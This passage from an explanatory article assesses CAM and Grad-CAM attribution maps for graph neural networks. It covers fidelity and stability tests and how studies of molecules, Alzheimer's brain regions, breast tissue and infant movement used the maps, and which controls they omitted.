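An explanation with a Fid+ of 0.1 and a Fid− of 0.1 scores 0.18, because it is sufficient but rarely necessary. In the earlier example where one copy of the motif is enough, an explanation with one copy scores 0 and an explanation with both scores 1. The score is therefore higher for complete explanations than for the smallest sufficient ones.

One comparison of methods used ten real datasets and explanations of ten edges. Grad-CAM was among the better methods for sufficiency, but its Fid+ didn't exceed 0.6 in any of the four settings tested. Plain gradients were by far the best at finding necessary edges and had the highest characterization score overall.

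Grad-CAM's sufficiency result is less impressive because PageRank, which ranks edges from the graph's structure without using the trained network, was also among the better methods. All of these tasks involved classifying single nodes. In such tasks, averaging gradients over the whole graph can highlight nodes that don't affect the target, so the results may not apply to whole-graph classifiers.

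The ranking of methods also depended heavily on the data. On artificial graphs with planted shapes, PageRank recovered the shapes best and plain gradients were among the worst. This was the reverse of the overall result on real data. On a graph of eBay transactions, GNNExplainer was clearly the best at explaining which transactions were fraudulent.

A third approach is to test whether an explanation helps train a better network. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) extract the most common highlighted pattern and train a new network with a penalty on gradients at nodes outside it. They then test the network on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. Their Explanation-Generalization Score is the percentage improvement over a network trained without the penalty.

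In Zhang and colleagues' main results for one type of network, the known correct explanations improved accuracy in every test, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. Each time, they report the best result among the remaining test groups, which makes positive scores more likely. On graphs with planted triangles, many of the eight methods scored zero. They attribute this mainly to their own procedure, which often reduced an explanation to a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so no nodes were left to penalise.

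This score is useful to a chemist because it measures whether an explanation identifies causes in the data, but it doesn't measure how well the explanation describes a particular network. If the original network relies on a shortcut, a map that correctly highlights the shortcut should score low, because a new network trained on the same shortcut won't do better on unfamiliar molecules.

Guo and colleagues included a random baseline, which Pope and colleagues' experiment lacked. For eight kinds of network on eight datasets, they used plain gradients to select the top 10% of the edges within two steps of a node, computed the characterization score, and subtracted the score for the same number of random edges. On a 100-point scale, three networks had average gains of 24 to 31 points, and the other five had gains of 14 or less. Because the same scoring method can be clearly better than chance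 on one network and only slightly better on another, a fidelity result for Grad-CAM on one architecture may also be hard to generalise.

Some researchers no longer use removal as their main test. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports fidelity for completeness but relies mainly on agreement with human-annotated explanations. This avoids damaged graphs but again assumes that the network uses the features people would choose.

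A more informative removal test for CAM or Grad-CAM would remove the same number of nodes for every method, include random nodes as a baseline, and report results for both blanking and deletion. It would also need to remove nodes in groups as well as one at a time, to detect redundancy.

### Small changes to the graph

A map is hard to trust if a trivial change to the molecule rearranges it. The most direct evidence on this for graphs is the test by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues described earlier, in which CAM's attribution accuracy varied least after small changes to molecules. But they measured agreement with a planted group, which can stay the same while scores shift among the other atoms. Comparing CAM or Grad-CAM maps directly before and after small changes would be more informative.

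One advantage of CAM and Grad-CAM is that they give the same map every time for a fixed network and graph, apart from rounding. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, and Di Mauro and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings. Even 1,600 rounds of optimisation did not produce a stable ranking.

A map can change a lot and still be correct. Suppose that in the path A–B–C–D, node A has an input feature of 1 and the other nodes have 0, and that the network has one graph convolution layer with a weight of 1 and a sum readout. The CAM scores are 0.50, 0.41, 0 and 0. If we add an edge between A and D, they become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. D's score rises from 0 to tie for the highest, while the logit rises only from 0.91 to 1. The new map is correct because D now receives A's message.

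Grad-CAM scores can also change abruptly because the gradients used to compute them can. With the head ReLU(e_1 − 1.5) from the earlier example, suppose A's activation in channel 1 is 2.04 and the other nodes keep their values of 2, 0 and 2. The mean is 1.51, the output is 0.01 and the Grad-CAM scores are 0.51, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If A's activation falls to 1.96, the mean is 1.49, the output and its gradient are 0, and so every Grad-CAM score is 0. CAM's output weights are fixed after training, so a small change in the final activations changes its unscaled scores only slightly.

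## What the maps have been used to claim about molecules, brains, tissue and movement

Researchers have used node maps to propose which chemical groups help a molecule enter the brain, which brain regions matter in Alzheimer's disease, which cell nuclei distinguish breast tumours and which infant movements predict cerebral palsy. The evidence for each claim may concern which inputs the network used to compute its output, whether the prediction depends on the highlighted nodes, or whether what those nodes represent matters outside the model.

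### Functional groups in molecules

A functional group is a set of bonded atoms that gives molecules a characteristic chemical behaviour. Pope and colleagues searched for such groups by collecting the pieces of molecules that Grad-CAM repeatedly highlighted. They used the three molecular tasks from their removal experiment, which were to predict whether a molecule enters the brain, inhibits β-secretase or activates the estrogen receptor.

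From each map they took every connected set of two or more atoms with scores above zero. They counted only exact matches, so a benzene ring and the same ring with one extra highlighted atom were different candidates. For each candidate they computed two ratios:

R_e = N_e / (N_p + N_n)

R_p = N_p / (N_p + N_n)

N_e is the number of times the candidate appears in the maps. N_p and N_n are the numbers of times it occurs in molecules with and without the property. Only candidates that occurred more than ten times were ranked by R_e, because a candidate that occurred once and was highlighted would get a perfect R_e of 1.

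The top candidates included groups with three halogen atoms for molecules that enter the brain, amides for those that inhibit β-secretase and aromatic rings for those that activate the estrogen receptor. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues give a longer account of the molecular work in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They conclude that the method can identify some functional groups without experiments, and they leave the other candidates for chemists to test.

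They also note that the top candidates were strongly associated with the property, but this follows partly from the ranking. They used only the maps of correctly classified molecules that had the property, so N_e can't exceed N_p, and R_e can't exceed R_p. A candidate with a high R_e must therefore be common among molecules with the property, even if the maps are random.

Suppose group X occurs in 20 molecules, all with the property, and the maps highlight it in 10 of them. Group Y occurs in 40 molecules, 20 of them with the property, and the maps highlight it in those 20. Both groups have an R_e of 0.5, although the maps highlight Y in every molecule that has the property and X in only half. The ratio N_e/N_p, which is 0.5 for X and 1 for Y, would show what the maps add to a count of the labels.

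R_p also needs to be compared with a baseline. About 77% of the molecules in the blood–brain barrier data can enter the brain, so a group with no effect would have an R_p of about 0.77. In the estrogen receptor data, the baseline would be about 0.13.

The support from earlier chemistry is uneven. For halogens, Pope and colleagues cite a directly relevant experiment on how halogenation affects a drug's passage into the brain. For aromatic rings, they cite a study of toxicity in zebrafish that concerns a different receptor from the one in their task. For amides, they cite work on how enzymes make and break down the cannabinoid anandamide, not on β-secretase. Common groups such as amides and aromatic rings appear in so much of the chemical literature that loose matches like these are easy to find.

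The same search on scene graphs gave results that can be judged without expertise. The top pairs were shelf and toiletries for indoor scenes, blue sky and clouds for outdoor scenes, ground and straw for country scenes, and pole and traffic lights for urban scenes. Pope and colleagues put little weight on these findings because they had constructed the dataset themselves. Keywords such as "cow" and "sheep" set the country label, so unless "straw" was also a keyword, the maps had highlighted something that merely accompanies farm animals. Maps of molecules could highlight an amide for the same reason.

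The mining identifies the groups of atoms whose final activations favoured the class. Pope and colleagues did not test whether replacing a particular amide would change the prediction, though that test would only require running the network again. Finding out whether the amide affects the real enzyme would require a laboratory experiment.

### Brain regions in Alzheimer's disease

In *Interpretable Graph Convolutional Network of Multi-Modality Brain Imaging for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) studied 755 people, of whom 182 were healthy, 476 had mild cognitive impairment and 97 had Alzheimer's disease. Each person's graph has 90 brain regions, with measurements from one kind of MRI scan and two kinds of PET scan. Edges join regions with similar measurements. The network has three graph convolution layers followed by three fully connected layers, and it told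 two groups apart with an average accuracy of 81.8%.

Zhou and colleagues applied node-averaged Grad-CAM to the last graph layer, clipped the negative scores and kept the 20 highest-scoring regions for each person. The putamen and pallidum, two structures deep in the brain, stood out in all three groups, including the healthy one. They conclude that both structures are important biomarkers for distinguishing the groups.

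This could be right, since a region might support "healthy" in healthy people and "Alzheimer's" in patients, and so score highly in both. But a region would also score highly in everyone if its activations were large. A map from an untrained network would help to separate the two explanations. If the putamen and pallidum also scored highest there, training could not be the reason.

Zhou and colleagues report no such control. They trained many networks by repeating five-fold cross-validation 50 times, but they report only how the accuracy varied, not how often the same regions ranked highest.

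The graph also makes a region's score harder to interpret. Every region has at least ten neighbours, so its receptive field probably covers most of the brain. Because the edges represent similar measurements rather than anatomical connections, a high score at the putamen may partly reflect a distant region with similar scan values.

Xing and colleagues used a different kind of brain graph, in which each of the 116 regions has its volume as its feature and the edges record how closely two regions' activity rises and falls together during a functional MRI scan. They trained on 212 people and tested on 80, reaching 90.0% accuracy. To make their map, they took the clipped gradient-times-activation scores from the single graph layer and averaged them over all test subjects.

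The left hippocampus ranked first, and Xing and colleagues also name the right hippocampus, the right precuneus, the right middle frontal cortex and the left precentral cortex. The hippocampus is a plausible result because it is well known to shrink in Alzheimer's disease, but comparing average volumes between patients and healthy people would probably have identified it without a network. Xing and colleagues report no such comparison and no map from an untrained network. They retrained the network from different starting values to see how much the auxiliary tasks of predicting age and gender contributed, but they don't report whether the map changed.

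Both studies used data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, but they emphasise different regions. Zhou and colleagues' list for Alzheimer's patients includes the thalamus, caudate nucleus and lingual gyrus, but not the hippocampus. The studies used different inputs and networks, so each map may accurately describe its own network, but they can't both be complete lists of the regions the disease affects.

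Averaging maps over a group can also hide disagreement between individuals. Suppose half the patients have scores of 1, 0 and 0.6 for regions P, Q and R, and the other half have 0, 1 and 0.6. The averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so R ranks first for the group although it isn't first in any patient. A reader would also miss that there are two kinds of patient.

Clipping negative scores to zero before averaging across people distorts the result, as it does when averaging across layers. A region that scores 1 in half the patients and −1 in the other half averages 0.5 instead of 0, and would rank above a region that scores 0.4 in everyone. In Xing and colleagues' study, 44 of the 80 test subjects were healthy, so most of the people whose scores were averaged for the "Alzheimer's" map did not have the disease. Separate averages for patients and healthy people would be easier to interpret, as would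 the share of people in whom each region ranks near the top.

These studies give evidence only about the activations their networks used. Neither study tests whether altering the named regions would change the prediction.

### Cell nuclei in breast tissue

Jaume and colleagues compared several explanation methods on 4,391 images of breast tissue, which three pathologists had labelled by consensus as benign, atypical or malignant. Each image is represented as a graph whose nodes are cell nuclei, 1,468 on average, and whose edges join nuclei that lie close together. Each node has features from an image network and the position of its nucleus. The classifier had a weighted F1 score of 74.2%.

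They compared GraphGrad-CAM, their layer-averaged version of Grad-CAM, with a graph version of Grad-CAM++, GNNExplainer, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and randomly chosen nuclei. Since no one knows which nuclei the map should highlight, they based their measures on five properties of nuclei that pathologists use: size, shape, shape variation, density and chromaticity (staining texture).

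Jaume and colleagues take the top-scoring nuclei in each image and compare how a property of those nuclei, such as area, is distributed in two classes. They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution must shift to match the other. They repeat this for selections of 5 to 50 nuclei and combine the results into a separability score for each concept.

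They then summarise the scores in three ways. Maximum separability is the highest of the five scores, and average separability is their mean. Correlated separability is the correlation between the scores and the importance that three pathologists gave to each concept for telling the two classes apart.

| Measure | Classes compared | GraphGrad-CAM | GNNExplainer | Random nuclei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
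| Maximum | Benign, atypical | 1.24 | 3.26 | 1.02 |
| Maximum | Benign, malignant | 4.41 | 6.24 | 1.26 |
| Maximum | Atypical, malignant | 3.36 | 3.48 | 1.11 |
| Average | Benign, atypical | 1.15 | 1.54 | 1.05 |
| Average | Benign, malignant | 2.57 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| Average | Atypical, malignant | 2.08 | 1.93 | 0.95 |
| Correlated | Benign, atypical | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.37 |
| Correlated | Benign, malignant | 0.57 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
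| Correlated | Atypical, malignant | 0.58 | 0.38 | −0.18 |

Jaume and colleagues combine the three comparisons by adding them up, counting benign against malignant twice because confusing those two is the most serious error. GraphGrad-CAM scores 13.42 for maximum, 8.37 for average and 1.71 for correlated separability, compared with 4.65, 4.00 and −1.17 for random nuclei. They conclude that GNNExplainer separates the classes best and that Grad-CAM++ agrees best with the pathologists, although its correlated separability of 1.74 is barely higher than GraphGrad-CAM's 1.71.

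This study is more informative than the brain studies because it includes a random baseline. Compared with that baseline, GraphGrad-CAM finds distinctive nuclei when one of the classes is malignant, but is barely better than chance at separating benign from atypical tissue. The agreement with pathologists is less certain because each correlation uses only five concepts. With five points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

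Separability measures whether the selected nuclei differ between classes of tissue, but a nucleus can be typical of malignant tissue without having much effect on the network's output. Jaume and colleagues consider fidelity an unsatisfactory measure because a map can have high fidelity and still be hard for a pathologist to understand. That criticism is fair, but they did not remove the selected nuclei to test whether the network's output depends on them.

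A stricter baseline would select the largest nuclei in each image without using a network. Malignant images contain 2,521 nuclei on average and atypical ones 635, so the 25 largest would probably be larger in malignant images for that reason alone. If this rule separated the classes as well as GraphGrad-CAM does, good separability would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

### Movement in infants

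Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, tested maps by altering the input to an existing ensemble of 70 graph networks. The ensemble predicts cerebral palsy from videos of high-risk infants, taken 9 to 18 weeks after the expected date of birth. Software reduces each video to a moving skeleton of 19 body points, which are the nodes. The ensemble's accuracy is 90.6%, but it detects only 71.4% of the infants who develop the condition.

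They divided the videos into five-second windows and kept those in which the networks agreed that the risk was clearly high or clearly low. For every window, they used all 70 networks to compute CAM and Grad-CAM scores for each joint. A joint counted as important if the middle half of the networks' scores lay above a threshold in a high-risk window, or below it in a low-risk window. The joints that met this condition most often formed the highlighted set.

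Next they slowed down or sped up either the highlighted joints or all the others, keeping limb lengths realistic, and ran the ensemble again. They used 493 windows of each kind. The table gives the largest changes in median predicted risk.

| Windows and starting risk | Method | Highlighted joints | Altering the highlighted joints | Altering the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, 0.02 | CAM | Arms and right leg | Rises to 0.20 | Rises to 0.05 |
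| Low risk, 0.02 | Grad-CAM | Right leg and right hip | Rises to 0.09 | Rises to 0.12 |
| High risk, 0.89 | CAM | Head | Hardly changes | Falls to 0.15 |
| High risk, 0.89 | Grad-CAM | Head, neck and shoulders | Hardly changes | Falls below 0.20 |

In the low-risk windows, CAM highlighted joints that had a large effect on the prediction. In the high-risk windows, where a clinician would most want an explanation, both methods highlighted the upper body, although the prediction depended far more on the speed of the other joints. Changing joint angles produced the same pattern with smaller effects. For example, larger angular movements of the joints CAM did not highlight lowered the predicted risk from 0.89 to about 0.50, while changes to the head barely affected it.

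The unhighlighted sets contain more joints, so we would expect altering them to have a larger effect. A random set of the same size as the highlighted one would have made the comparison fairer. But the difference in size doesn't explain why altering the highlighted joints had almost no effect.

Pellano and colleagues suggest that their alterations may have missed the relevant aspects of head movement, or that the ensemble may depend mainly on the limbs. Another possibility is that the graph layers carried evidence from the limbs into the head's activations. This would be easy to check by speeding up the limbs and recomputing the map. If the head's scores fell along with the predicted risk, some of the evidence shown at the head must have come from the limbs.

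The result also shows that agreement between networks isn't enough to establish that a joint matters to the prediction. Joints counted as important only if they scored consistently across the ensemble, yet the maps still highlighted joints whose movement hardly affected the prediction. If message passing shifts the evidence in the same direction in most of the networks, their maps will highlight the same wrong joint.

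CAM and Grad-CAM agree only partly. In the example window that Pellano and colleagues show, the joint with the highest CAM score, 0.53, has a Grad-CAM score of zero. Seven joints in that window score zero under Grad-CAM, and two do under CAM. Since the methods rank nodes identically at the last layer of a network with a mean readout and a linear head, the disagreement probably comes from differences in the layer, the readout or the processing of the scores. Agreement between the methods is weak confirmation, because both start from the network's activations.

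Pellano and colleagues conclude that the speed of the arms, hips and legs strongly influences the ensemble's predicted risk. Their evidence for this is good, but for the high-risk windows it comes from altering joints that the maps had left out. It doesn't show whether slow limb movement is a useful sign of cerebral palsy, and they call for prospective clinical studies to find out.

### Plausible findings from untrained networks

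Experts often judge a map by its plausibility, meaning how well it matches what they already know, but a plausible map need not depend on anything the network has learned. Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, tested this difference directly in a study of gene activity that didn't involve graphs. Grundy trained a network to recognise 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes, with an accuracy of 93.1%, then used gradient times input to rank the genes for each type.

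The top genes included well-known markers of the tissues in which the tumours arise. They also had 54 statistically significant associations with published gene sets, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes of similar activity. But untrained networks also produced significant associations that fitted the tissue, as did ranking the genes by average activity, so these results are not strong evidence that the network had learned biology.

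This probably happens because gradient times input multiplies each gene's gradient by its activity. Liver tissue makes a lot of albumin, so the albumin gene can rank highly for liver tumours even if the network's weights are random. CAM and Grad-CAM also multiply by activations, so they could have the same problem. In an untrained graph network, nodes with large input features or many neighbours can have large activations, and a map that highlights them may still look meaningful to an expert.

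Altering the genes separated the rankings better. Grundy replaced the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how far the classifier's margin fell:

| Ranking | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average gene activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradients | Less than 1 |
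| Random genes of similar activity | Less than 1 |

Training clearly improved the ranking, but the untrained network's ranking had about 70% of the trained ranking's effect. Comparing the trained ranking only with random genes would have made the whole difference look like a result of learning. Retraining from different random starts also changed the marker sets considerably. Their average Jaccard index was 0.23, which for two lists of ten genes would mean fewer than four in common.

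Overlap with known biology needs a baseline for the same reason. For maps of DNA sequences, researchers often report how much the highlighted positions overlap with a known binding site. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) reports that the overlap expected by chance varied 3.6-fold across 268 DNA-binding proteins, purely because of the geometry of the binding sites. A raw overlap that is well above chance for one protein can therefore be close to chance for another.

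A similar calculation applies to the brain maps. If neurologists would accept 30 of the 90 regions as plausible in Alzheimer's disease, a random choice of 20 regions would include six or seven of them on average. A paper could easily cite many studies linking those six or seven to the disease.

Some recent graph studies check whether attributions depend on training. Sanocki and Zavadlav (2026), in *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks*, predict properties of porous crystals made of metal-containing clusters and organic linkers. They include a control with randomised network parameters, although they use integrated gradients instead of CAM. They also divide each crystal into chemical building blocks before training and assign scores to those blocks. This avoids assembling groups from highlighted atoms afterwards, but a pattern that spans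 two blocks can't appear as a unit.

The next table shows which controls each study reports for its maps. The entry for Pope and colleagues covers only their search for functional groups, because their removal experiment tested whole maps and not particular groups.

| Study | Random selection | Untrained network | Agreement across networks | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
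| Zhou and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Xing and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Jaume and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pellano and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grundy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Hypotheses, shortcuts and claims about the world

Researchers need the least evidence for a map when they use it to choose what to test next. If chemists have time to test ten groups out of several hundred, a list from Grad-CAM may be a reasonable place to start, since a bad suggestion wastes one experiment. But the list should still do better than a simpler one, such as the groups most strongly associated with the label, the largest nuclei or the brain regions that differ most between patients and healthy people.

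Maps are also useful for finding shortcuts, because a shortcut is something the network does and researchers can test for it by altering the input. In Jaume and colleagues' tissue graphs, for example, each nucleus's features include its position in the image, so the network could in principle learn where tumours tend to lie in the images. If the maps favoured the middle of every image, researchers would have good reason to shuffle the positions and see whether accuracy fell.

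*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that attribution exposed potential shortcuts in models of individual cells that accuracy alone did not reveal, and that the biological conclusions depended on suitable baselines and controls. A suspicious map can point to a shortcut, but a normal-looking map doesn't rule one out, because the shortcut may not show up at any particular node. For example, if slides from one hospital are slightly darker, every nucleus may carry the same misleading evidence, and the map will look normal.

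The decisive evidence for a claim about the world has to come from outside the network. Chemists can make two molecules that differ only in the proposed group and measure the property. Neurologists can't replace a brain region, but they can check whether its measurements predict the disease in a new group of patients. Clinicians can record infants' limb speed and compare it with the later diagnosis.
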